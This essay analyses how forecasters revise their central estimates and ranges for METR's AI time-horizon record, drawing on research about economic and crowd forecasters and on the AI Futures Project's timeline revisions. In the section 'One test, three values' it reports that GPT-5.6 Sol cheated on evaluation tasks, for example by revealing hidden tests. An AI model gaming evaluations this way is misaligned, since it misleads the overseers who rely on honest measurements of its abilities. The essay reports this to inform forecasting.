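The January forecast implied that the record would be about 6.5 hours by early February. Opus 4.6 reached 12, which was 0.9 doublings higher. To revise the forecast, split it into two parts:

horizon in December = level now + growth from now until December

in doublings. The growth between November and February is already in the new level, so only 10.7 months of growth remain. At the January forecast's pace of one doubling every 5.7 months, that gives 44 hours. A forecaster who instead multiplied 12 hours by the original fivefold growth would get 60 hours and count the first two and a half months twice.

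Estimating the new growth rate from the last two models would be a much bigger mistake. The record rose by 1.3 doublings in the 2.5 months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If that pace continued, the horizon would be nearly 600 hours in December.

Suppose first that all the uncertainty in the January range was about the growth rate. Applying its doubling times of 4.3 to 8.1 months to the remaining 10.7 months gives a range of 30 to 67 hours. The new range is wider in hours (37, up from 25) but narrower in doublings (1.15, down from 1.4), because less growth is left to predict.

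But this range is too narrow. If only the growth rate had been in doubt, the January forecast would have put the February record at between 6.0 and 7.2 hours, and 12 hours would have been almost impossible. The surprise shows that a single model can land far from the trend, and the last model that METR measures before the end of the year may do so too. If the standard deviation of these departures is half a doubling, the 60% range becomes 27 to 72 hours. This is 1.4 doublings wide, the same as in January, but less of the width now comes from doubt about growth and more from doubt about individual models.

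### One-off jump or faster trend?

So far, the revision has treated Opus 4.6 as a one-off jump, after which growth returns to its earlier pace. The same result could also mean that the trend is faster than the forecaster thought, or that the tasks happened to suit the model.

| How the forecaster reads the result | Level in February | Doubling time from then on | Centre for 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
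| Luck on the public tasks | 7.2 hours | 5.7 months | 26 hours |
| One-off jump | 12 hours | 5.7 months | 44 hours |
| Faster trend | 12 hours | 3.5 months | 100 hours |

The choice between these readings affects the revision more than anything else. Cotra gave no new range, but her new guess was that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it. She doesn't show how she reached that number, but starting from 12 hours and applying the 2025 doubling time gives almost the same result.

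A single model is weak evidence about the trend when it comes so soon after the last one. If the doubling time had been 3.5 months all along, the expected record in early February would have been 7.9 hours instead of 6.5. That difference explains less than a third of the surprise, so even someone who believes in the faster trend has to attribute most of the surprise to a jump or to luck. If models typically deviate from the trend by half a doubling, the result is about 2.3 times as likely under the faster trend. A forecaster who had given that trend a 30% chance should now give it about 50%.

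An equal-weight mix of the one-off jump and the faster trend, each given the spread of the 27–72 hour range, has a median of 66 hours and a 60% range of 36 to 123 hours. This range is 1.8 doublings wide, so the February result has widened the forecast in both hours and doublings. This can happen whenever evidence makes the weights on two competing trends more equal.

Waiting for results from more models helps less than forecasters might hope. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's intervals are too wide to show short-term trends. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, overlap substantially even though the models came out 15 months apart. The objection is partly right. The overlap overstates the uncertainty about the difference between two models, because errors they share cancel out in the comparison. But the results that best distinguish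 a jump from a faster trend come from the most capable models, for which METR's suite has the fewest useful tasks.

Arguments about causes can therefore matter as much as the data. According to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power and can no longer expand so quickly.

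In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in horizons may therefore have taken little improvement in ability. This doesn't explain the fast growth of 2025, which took place above 30 minutes, where the relation between length and difficulty is close to a straight line.

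Cotra describes an effect in the opposite direction. People can split a month-long software project into parts much more easily than a one-hour bug fix. If very long projects are mostly made up of shorter tasks, an AI system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, and its measured horizon could rise sharply without a matching change in ability. She doubts this would fully work, but the possibility gives the range a long upper tail.

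By November there was more evidence of acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a METR study of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support a single step up with Claude Mythos and no change in the trend, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Unreleased models count for Cotra's question only once METR publishes a horizon for them.

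### When METR corrects a result

METR first reported a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 on 20 February. On 3 March it fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, and the estimate fell to 12 hours. The old method included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

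A forecaster who has already updated on the 14.5 hours should undo that update and redo it with 12. For example, a forecaster estimating the model's true ability might have expected 6.5 hours and weight METR's measurement equally with that expectation, giving each a standard deviation of half a doubling.

| Procedure | Estimated level | Standard deviation, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Update on 14.5 hours | 9.7 hours | 0.35 |
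| Undo it, then update on 12 hours | 8.8 hours | 0.35 |
| Keep it, and add 12 hours as a second result | 10.4 hours | 0.29 |

Adding the corrected figure as a second result raises the estimate from 9.7 to 10.4 hours, although METR corrected the figure downward. It also narrows the range by 18%, as if METR had tested the model twice.

A forecaster who kept the earlier forecast can easily undo an update. Without it, a forecaster using the bell-curve model can subtract the old result's precision from the current precision and remove its weighted contribution from the mean. If the correction also changes the results for earlier models, the forecaster has to re-estimate the trend. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's result by about 0.28 doublings, or one month of progress at the 2025 pace.

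A correction also shows that METR's analysis can contain mistakes, and its intervals account for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs but not for such mistakes. METR acknowledges that one error raises concern about others. Allowing for a further correction with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings would widen the January range by only 6%, because the uncertainty about growth is much larger. The allowance should probably be skewed downward, since most of the alternatives METR tried gave lower 50% horizons.

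#### When the test itself changes

METR's change of task suite in January resembled a correction, but it also changed what METR measures. Estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. A forecaster should therefore take both the doubling time and the starting level from the new suite, without counting the change as fresh evidence that AI progress had sped up. For Opus 4.5, the effects of the new suite and the March correction roughly cancelled. The suite raised its horizon to 5.3 hours and the correction lowered it by at most 20%, leaving it between 4.3 and 5.3 hours, a range that includes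 the 4.8 hours Cotra had started from.

A forecast made on one task suite but judged on another also needs to allow for the conversion between them. For the five 2025 models that METR measured on both suites, the estimates rose by between 7% and 55%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 doublings. Allowing for this variation would widen Cotra's range by about 3%. Switching to very different tasks could have a much larger effect.

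### When the result has only a lower limit

In March 2026 METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its public chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite.

The wrong way to use a capped result is to enter it as 16. The forecaster should instead ask, for each possible horizon, how likely METR would have been to report "at least 16 hours". METR's interval corresponds to an error of about 0.7 doublings, which gives these probabilities:

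| True horizon | Chance of a reading of 16 hours or more |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 7% |
| 12 hours | 27% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 80% |
| 32 hours | 93% |

The forecaster gets the revised distribution by multiplying their earlier probability for each horizon by the figure in the second column, then rescaling so that the total is 100%. By the end of March, the one-off jump implied a level of about 15 hours and the faster trend about 17. A forecaster who expected 16 hours, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, should move to 18.8 hours and a standard deviation of 0.44 doublings. Entering the result as exactly 16 hours would leave the centre at 16 and lower the standard deviation to 0.41 doublings, making the range too low and too narrow.

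The December centre rises by 18% under either trend. The result is only weak evidence for one trend over the other, because a reading above 16 hours was roughly 50% likely under both.

The less likely a capped result seemed beforehand, the more it should change a forecast. The January forecast gave about a 76% chance that the record would exceed 16 hours by the end of the year. Someone who learned only that it had could cut off the lowest 24% of the distribution, which would raise the median to 29 hours and leave a 60% range of 21 to 44 hours. The date also matters. The forecast implied a record of about 8 hours at the end of March, so passing 16 hours that early was much stronger evidence than passing it in December would have been.

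### One test, three values

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed another problem. METR reported on 26 June that the model had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard setup, for example by finding ways to reveal a task's hidden tests. Its time horizon depends on what happens to those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
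| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these three figures a robust measurement. They also come from one set of runs, so a forecaster should not average them or count them as separate results.

These readings differ by up to 4.6 doublings, but using one rather than another might change a careful forecast by only about half a doubling. If a forecaster by then expected about 30 hours, again with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the 11.3-hour figure would get a weight of 30% and lower the estimate to 22 hours. The 71-hour figure has such a wide interval that it would get a weight of 4% and raise the estimate to 31. The 270-hour figure is far beyond what the suite can measure, so it is best treated as another "at least 16 hours", which would raise the estimate to about 32.

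The standard method is the relevant one for forecasting the published record, and its result of 11.3 hours would not have beaten Opus 4.6. To estimate the model's true ability, the forecaster has to decide whether the model could have solved the tasks without cheating.

METR judged that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A forecaster who took this judgement as confirmation that the trend was continuing would count the trend twice.

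Missing measurements can mislead in a similar way. In the summer, METR's chart had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR cites limited capacity, and its policy is to publish once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. The strongest models are the hardest to measure with the existing tasks, so published horizons can stay flat while models improve.

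### Where the forecast stood in late November

On 20 November METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and "about a working week" is imprecise.

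If it means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the record is at the upper end of Cotra's January range.

| Forecast for 31 December | Centre | 60% range |
|---|---|---|
| January | 24 hours | 15 to 40 hours |
| After Opus 4.6, one-off jump | 44 hours | 27 to 72 hours |
| After Opus 4.6, equal mixture | 66 hours | 36 to 123 hours |
| Cotra's own revision | Over 100 hours | None given |

The one-off jump comes closest, but this doesn't mean that growth returned to its earlier pace. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, according to AFP, and METR's update came 11 weeks later. For early September, the one-off jump implied a record of 27 hours and the faster trend implied 46. The 40-hour horizon is nearer to the faster trend, which is consistent with the reported doubling time. The forecasts that assumed fast growth look too high mainly because they included growth up to 31 December, while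 the published record stops at the last model METR has measured. Forecasters predicting a published figure should therefore subtract the usual delay from the growth period. An 11-week delay would lower the faster trend's central estimate for December from 100 hours to about 60.

The suite that METR used for most of the year could not have settled the question, because it had no tasks longer than 30 hours and gave unreliable results above 16 hours, while three quarters of Cotra's January distribution lay above 16 hours. It could rule out her lowest outcomes but could hardly distinguish 24 hours from 40. A limited measurement like this is more useful for resolving questions about thresholds than questions about an exact value. Manifold's market resolves each threshold separately, so a credible result of "at least 16 hours" can settle the thresholds up to 16 hours and leave the higher ones open.

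The longer tasks can in principle settle more, though they make the measure somewhat different from the one used in January. Cotra had expected METR to add tasks and said that she wasn't thinking too hard about the effect. A result near 40 hours would be hard to judge against her range, which ends there. A correction as large as the one in March would lower 40 hours to 32, and an equally large upward correction would put the result outside the range. Cotra also defined the 80th percentile partly by whether METR could bound the horizon at all. If METR publishes 40 hours with a usable interval, the result arguably falls inside her range, while "at least 40 hours" would put it above the upper end.

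In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam raises a different objection, that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of the research tasks that AI handles inside companies such as OpenAI and Google. That would be a reason to widen a forecast of AI's practical usefulness or lower its centre. It doesn't affect a forecast of METR's published horizon unless METR makes its tasks more like that work. The November update took a step in that direction by asking models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, so the published horizon may come to depend heavily on how much weight METR gives such tasks.

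## How do forecasters in other fields revise their uncertainty?

For decades, economic forecasters have given probability distributions for the same outcome at successive dates, so researchers can check whether forecasters change the width of their distributions as well as the centre. About 40 people answer the US Survey of Professional Forecasters each quarter, and about 55 answer a similar survey that the European Central Bank runs for the euro area. Participants divide 100% probability among ranges of growth or inflation for the current calendar year, such as 1–2% and 2–3%. The target stays the same from the first quarter to the fourth, so each year produces a fixed-event series of four distributions.

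### Do economists' ranges narrow over the year?

In *Are professional forecasters Bayesian*, Sebastiano Manzan tested the simplest Bayesian model, in which each data release makes a forecaster more precise, so precision should never fall from one quarter to the next. He studied 32 US forecasters from 1992 to 2013 and 35 euro-area forecasters from 1999 to 2013. Average precision rose over the year for most forecasters, but many sometimes gave a wider distribution than they had a quarter earlier. At the 5% significance level, his formal test rejected the model for 45% of the forecasters of US growth, 62% for US inflation, 74% for euro-area growth and 77% for euro-area inflation.

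On 30 October 2003, the US government reported that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 7.2% in the third quarter, far faster than forecasters had expected. Of the 20 forecasters who answered surveys in both the third and fourth quarters, 13 widened their distributions. Yet the standard deviation of the average of the group's distributions fell from 0.80 to 0.68 percentage points. A pooled range can therefore narrow even when most members widen theirs, for example because they disagree less about the centre.

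Some of the widening came from how the survey divided growth into intervals. Four forecasters had put 100% on growth of 2–3% and then moved part of it to 3–4%. Manzan points out that forecasters would have to report this kind of change if they first thought every value from 2% to 3% equally likely, and then every value from 2.5% to 3.5%. The true variance is 0.08 both times, but the usual formula gives a negative variance for the first answer, which analysts can only treat as zero, and 0.17 for the second.

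The end intervals caused a bigger problem in early 2009. The lowest interval in the euro-area survey was "below −1%", and forecasters gave it an average probability of about 70%. Their distributions looked narrow because the survey offered no way to spread probability over deeper recessions. A quarter later the bank had extended the intervals down to −6%, and uncertainty appeared to jump. Manzan rebuilt the affected distributions around each person's single best guess and still found many cases where the distribution widened.

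Forecasters were more likely to widen their ranges after a surprise. Manzan measured each surprise as the distance between the data release and the forecaster's previous mean, divided by that forecaster's previous standard deviation. For euro-area growth, a surprise of one standard deviation raised the ratio of new variance to old by 0.32 if it was positive and 0.42 if it was negative. For US growth, a positive surprise of that size raised the ratio by 0.91, while negative surprises had no clear effect. Widening was also more common after a forecaster had used only a few intervals, which could be the rounding problem again or a correction of a range that had been too narrow.

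Widening a range after a surprise is evidence against Manzan's simple model, but not against Bayesian updating in general. His model assumes that forecasters know how noisy each release is. When they don't, as in the earlier example of an AI model landing three doublings from trend, a result far from the forecast should widen the range. Manzan's explanation is that forecasters mostly update in a Bayesian way but underestimate uncertainty early in the year and correct it later. Some may not be paying attention to the width of their ranges. When the US panel answered questions about its methods in November 2009, 17 participants said they produced their distributions only for the survey.

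### A different test, and the opposite answer

In *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024) argue that even a perfect forecaster would fail Manzan's formal test. Manzan regressed fourth-quarter precision on first-quarter precision and the revisions in between, and checked whether the intercept was zero and every slope was one. Economists designed this check for means. When applied to precision, it requires the fourth-quarter figure to equal the third-quarter figure on average, which doesn't allow for learning from the latest data.

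Allowing a nonzero intercept doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster's variance correctly halves between the third and fourth quarters, from 0.4 to 0.2 in calm years and from 0.8 to 0.4 in turbulent ones. A regression of the later variance on the earlier one has a slope of 0.5, so the test rejects the forecaster. Clements and colleagues prove a similar result for a standard model in which large shocks make the next period more volatile. The correct slope there is

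slope = α / (α + φ²)

where α is the effect of a squared shock on the next period's variance and φ is the share of one period's value that carries over to the next. With α at 0.3 and φ at 0.5, the slope is 0.55.

They replaced the regression with two tests of whether uncertainty moves in the right direction. The first averages each forecaster's change in variance from one quarter to the next, across all years in which that person answered four times. It rejects only if the variance rose by more than chance could explain. The second squares the revisions in variance between each earlier quarter and the fourth. On average, these squared revisions should stay the same or shrink as the starting quarter moves from the first to the second to the third.

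The data run up to 2019, and each entry in the table below is a range across three measures of uncertainty. The table covers people with at least seven complete years and counts rejections at the 10% level.

| Forecast | Forecasters | Rejected by the regression | Rejected by the first new test | Rejected by the second new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US growth | 37 | 28–31 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| US inflation | 36 | 29–33 | 2 | 2–6 |
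| Euro-area growth | 42 | 37–39 | 0 | 1 |
| Euro-area inflation | 44 or 45 | 37–43 | 0 | 1–4 |
| Euro-area unemployment | 39 | 33–34 | 0–1 | 1–4 |

A test at the 10% level can reject about one forecaster in ten by chance, so these results give little reason to think that economists' ranges tend to widen over the year. Clements and colleagues go too far in calling the results strong evidence for Bayesian learning. As they acknowledge, the tests probably have little power with so few years per person. The tests also check only that uncertainty doesn't rise, so a forecaster who moved the centre of the range every quarter but never changed its width would pass both.

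Some narrowing also happens without the forecaster learning anything about the future. By the fourth quarter, the government has published growth for three of the year's four quarters. If the quarters are independent and equally uncertain, Manzan's model implies that the unknown part of the year's growth has a variance of 3 units in the second quarter, 2 in the third and 1 in the fourth. The range should then shrink by 42% between the second quarter and the fourth.

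An earlier study by Clements, which Manzan describes, gives better evidence on the amount of narrowing. Clements compared forecasters' stated uncertainty with their later errors and found that they understated uncertainty at long horizons and overstated it at short ones. Their ranges narrowed too little overall, because they started too narrow and ended too wide.

### Does movement match the fall in uncertainty?

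Augenblick and Rabin proved that a Bayesian's expected movement in beliefs equals the expected fall in uncertainty. They applied this theorem to three large sets of real forecasts. In the table, a ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction above 1 means that beliefs moved too much for what the forecasters learned.

| Forecasts | Size of the data | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
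| Volunteers on geopolitical events, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, an algorithm that gives win probabilities during baseball games | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a betting market, during sports matches | 286,257 events | 1.05 |

The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% too much. The organisers paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. Random error in the reported probabilities would also add movement, but it would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points at a belief of 50% to explain the whole excess, and Augenblick and Rabin find that implausible. If a forecast of a quantity moved 20% too much, its first range would have had to be about 10% wider to justify the later revisions.

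The ratio doesn't show whether people end up too certain or not certain enough. In a simulation with 20 signals, Augenblick and Rabin got a ratio of 1.14 when people gave earlier beliefs 95% of their proper weight at each step, and 1.16 when people gave each new signal 115% of its proper weight. The first error leaves people less certain than they should be, and the second leaves them more certain. So if two forecasters have the same excess movement, one may need to widen their ranges and the other to narrow them.

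The other two results are closer to 1. Betfair's ratio falls to 1.01 without trades smaller than 1% of the average, so much of its excess was probably trading noise. The baseball algorithm's forecasts move slightly too little, which shows that forecasts from a model can break the rule too. The algorithm looks up how often teams won from similar positions over roughly the past ten years. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that those games may no longer be a good guide, or that the algorithm uses information at one point in a game and drops it later.

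#### Crowd forecasts on Metaculus

Crowd forecasts on Metaculus also moved more than their uncertainty fell. For 5,335 questions up to March 2023, movement over the second half of each question's life averaged 0.0238 and the fall in uncertainty averaged 0.0191, a ratio of 1.25. For the 199 AI questions, the figures were 0.0219 and 0.0144, a ratio of 1.52.

These ratios are weak evidence of overreaction. Independent noise in each reading adds twice its variance to the movement measured at each step, and the data have about 90 readings per question, so noise with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point could explain the excess, even for AI. Some questions also ask for a number or a date, and p(1 − p) isn't the variance of those forecasts. Tests of single questions mostly can't reject Bayesian updating, with average p-values of 0.43 overall and 0.41 for AI, but a single question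 has too little movement for such a test to detect a modest bias.

### Weak evidence moves people too much, strong evidence too little

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports an experiment that helps explain why some studies find overreaction and others underreaction. A computer picked a green or a purple deck of cards with equal probability. The 500 participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck held, saw one card from the chosen deck, and stated the probability of each deck. In the main version, one deck's share of diamonds equaled the other's share of spades. For example, if diamonds made up 55% of the green deck and 45% of the purple deck, seeing a diamond should raise the probability of green from 50% to 55%. The experiment used 16 strengths of evidence, many weaker than those in earlier research.

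Participants gave too much weight to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Augenblick and colleagues measure strength as the logarithm of how many times likelier the card is under one deck than the other. Their fitted curve is

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

which gives these answers:

| Correct probability | Probability people give | Weight on the evidence, relative to the correct weight |
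|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 76% | 0.8 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.7 |

The experiment measured probabilities rather than ranges, but its weights can be applied to range widths, because giving evidence 0.7 times its proper weight is the same as believing that its precision is 0.7 times the true figure. In the earlier time-horizon example, one evaluation should halve a variance of 1. A forecaster who gives it 0.7 times its proper weight moves the centre too little and narrows the range too little, and the "80%" range covers about 83% of outcomes. If a long run of very weak results carries the same total information and the forecaster gives each result 1.9 times its proper weight, the centre moves too far, the range becomes too narrow, and its coverage falls to about 69%.

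The same forecaster may keep a range too wide after a major evaluation and narrow it too much after months of minor news. The excessive narrowing may be smaller when several results arrive together. Participants who saw three cards at once gave too little weight to the number of cards, which would partly offset their overreaction to each card.

Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in markets, where news usually provides little information about a distant outcome and more as the outcome approaches. They compared movement with uncertainty reduction in betting on more than 20,000 sporting events and in options on the S&P 500, a US share index. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction early on in both, but in the options data the difference vanished or reversed in the last two weeks. Option prices reflect investors' dislike of risk as well as their beliefs, so the betting data are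 the cleaner comparison.

### Finance chiefs who miss

Company executives had much worse ranges to begin with. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 of executives' stock-market return forecasts over ten years. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. If the ranges were centred correctly on average and returns were roughly bell-shaped, they should have been about 2.7 times as wide. Executives lowered the bottom of the range when markets were turbulent, but those were also the times when their ranges fell furthest short of the width they needed.

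Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual chief financial officers through 14,800 one-year forecasts over 12 years. The centres of their ranges were unbiased, but the ranges were too narrow. After an outcome fell outside their range, they made the next one considerably wider. According to figures Benefits Canada quotes from the paper, the average executive widened the range by about 7.5 percentage points after a miss but needed another 23.1 to be calibrated, which is about a quarter of the necessary correction. Even the executives with the longest records never became calibrated.

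Boutros and colleagues argue that the executives learn in a Bayesian way, but start with such strong beliefs about how little returns vary that a few misses hardly change their beliefs. As a rough calculation, suppose an executive begins with ranges that cover 36% of outcomes and updates the estimated variance after each result. After ten independent outcomes, coverage should reach about 73% if the initial belief counts as much as 4 observations, but only about 52% if it counts as much as 40.

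A forecaster can therefore be right to widen a range after a miss and still leave it far too narrow. The economists Manzan studied may also have widened their ranges too little after surprises. Neither group is evidence that experienced people naturally arrive at the right width.

### What carries over to AI?

The economic evidence comes from outcomes that resolve every year, in series with decades of history, so a finance chief can look up how much annual returns have varied. Forecasters of time horizons have only a few years of measurements, made with changing methods, and nobody has yet observed an outcome for the date of AGI. If people underestimate the noise in stock returns, they could easily underestimate it in AI progress, where they have fewer misses to learn from. A surprising AI result should also change the estimated noise level more than a surprising growth figure does, because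 there is less past data on AI.

Ranges in economic surveys narrow as the year passes, but only some AI forecasts do so for the same reason. When forecasting the best benchmark score at the end of the year, the current record is the minimum and less time remains for new models, much as published quarters settle part of the year's growth. A forecast of AGI by some distant year has no part of the outcome settled in this way, so its range should narrow only when the forecaster learns something about progress or about how much progress the milestone requires.

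Researchers can test AI forecasts for excess movement before the milestones are reached, because the movement theorem and the tests of Clements and colleagues require only a record of forecasts on the same question at successive dates. Limited data makes this difficult. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test on data with a total movement below 3. The 199 AI questions on Metaculus had a total of about 4.4, but many of them probably moved together when a new model came out, so they contain less independent evidence than that total suggests.

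The results on signal strength apply most directly to long-range forecasts. Most of a week's AI news is very weak evidence about whether AGI will exist by 2040, and the card experiment suggests that people will read too much into it. The options data support the same conclusion but cover months rather than decades. People may react too little to a rare result that bears strongly on the question, such as a large workplace trial.

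How wide a forecaster's ranges are also seems to be partly a personal habit, which could make up for some of the missing outcomes. In Manzan's data, economists who were more certain than their colleagues in the first quarter were usually more certain in the next one too (rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.81). Among geopolitical forecasters with above-average activity, excess movement in one half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the other half. Ben-David and colleagues found that executives whose ranges for the stock market were too narrow made a similar mistake about their own firms. A forecaster's record on AI questions that resolve within a year may therefore be evidence about the width of the same person's range for AGI, although nobody can yet check whether the habit extends that far.

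## How have published AI forecasts been revised?

The economic surveys collect the centre and width of every forecast on a fixed schedule, but AI forecasters tend to publish only a central date, at irregular intervals. The event they are forecasting also often changes from one forecast to the next. Their published forecasts show fairly well how the central dates moved, but only occasionally how the ranges widened or narrowed.

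### Two forecasters, eight years of medians

The AI Futures Project has an unusually long record of forecasts because its members went back through their old posts, tweets and survey answers. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows how Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates for AGI have changed since 2018. The group now defines AGI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

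| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
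| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row subtracts about 1.5 years because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that both medians moved earlier by that much. In August 2026, the group said its timelines had become slightly shorter again.

Lifland estimated Kokotajlo's first two medians from the 30% chance, and later 40% chance, that Kokotajlo had given of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. The 2030 date from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, so some of the 20-year drop during 2020 may come from the change of question. Other entries are for the automation of 99% of remote jobs or for an "intelligence explosion".

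Since then his median has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030. It fell to 2027 after he joined OpenAI in 2022. It rose to 2028 in early 2025, mainly because Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic persuaded him that a system could master a benchmark of AI research tasks and still be some way from doing a researcher's job. It rose again later that year as progress fell behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

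In 2021, Lifland gave less weight to forecasts that advanced AI would arrive soon, because he thought people who expect this are more likely to work on AI. He moved his own forecast earlier, to 2050, in July 2022, after AI systems did far better than he had predicted on MATH and MMLU, which test mathematics and general knowledge. He says he no longer remembers exactly why he made some of his later revisions. One of them, to 2035 in mid-2024, came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines, which is new evidence only if those people knew something he didn't.

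The movement theorem gives a rough check on whether he moved too much, although it applies to means and these are medians. His squared moves from 2021 to April 2026 add up to about 270, so a first forecast with a standard deviation of 16 years would have justified all of them. His 2021 forecast was much wider than that, with a chance above 10% by 2036 and only about two thirds by 2100. The direction of the moves is more suspicious, since the first five were all toward earlier dates. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would have been 1 in 16.

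### New data, corrected models and changed questions

The April 2026 revision comes closest to a response to new data. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had added METR's results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and cut their estimates of how long the time horizon currently takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one.

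In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project calculated that raising Kokotajlo's doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 would move his date from June to October 2028. If the effect is proportional, the cut from 5.5 months to 4 brought the date forward by about a year. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. Together these account for the full 1.5-year shift, although the two effects won't simply add in a model where growth speeds up.

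Perhaps a third of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast came from a new judgement about what the milestone requires. The faster doubling time reflects new data, but also METR's switch to a new task suite and its re-examination of old results.

In 2025 the forecasters changed their dates mostly because they had corrected their models. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when AI companies would have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task their best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Their model assumed that AI would increasingly speed up research before then. If the speed-up is 1.1 times today and 8.5 times at the milestone, the formula should have given 1.87 times at the halfway point. A coding error made it 3.06 times, which made the model's median date about nine months earlier.

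A computational physicist also published a long critique of the model and its code. One objection was that the model treated two uncertain inputs as known. It set the current time horizon at exactly 15 minutes, and in the faster-than-exponential case it made each doubling take exactly 10% less time than the last. The forecasters accepted several criticisms but did not accept that these undermined the main conclusion. In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down ("downlift").

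The group then rebuilt the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that, with every input at Lifland's median estimate, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller estimated boost from AI before coding is fully automated. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, as did the need for computing power to run experiments. Revised estimates of other inputs added the last year, including 0.6 years because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected. So at most about an eighth of the delay came directly from AI progress falling short of the earlier forecast.

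The five-year correction reflects how the model was built and is not evidence that AI had slowed down. A model whose construction can put it off by five years needs a wider range than its inputs alone would give. Lifland allowed for this in April 2025 by putting his own median for the superhuman coder at 2030, later than his models' results, partly in case the models were wrong. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

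Forecasts can also change without new evidence about AI. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one reader gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research and development, with a 25% chance by mid-2028. After thinking more carefully, the reader moved towards slightly longer timelines and said these views weren't very stable.

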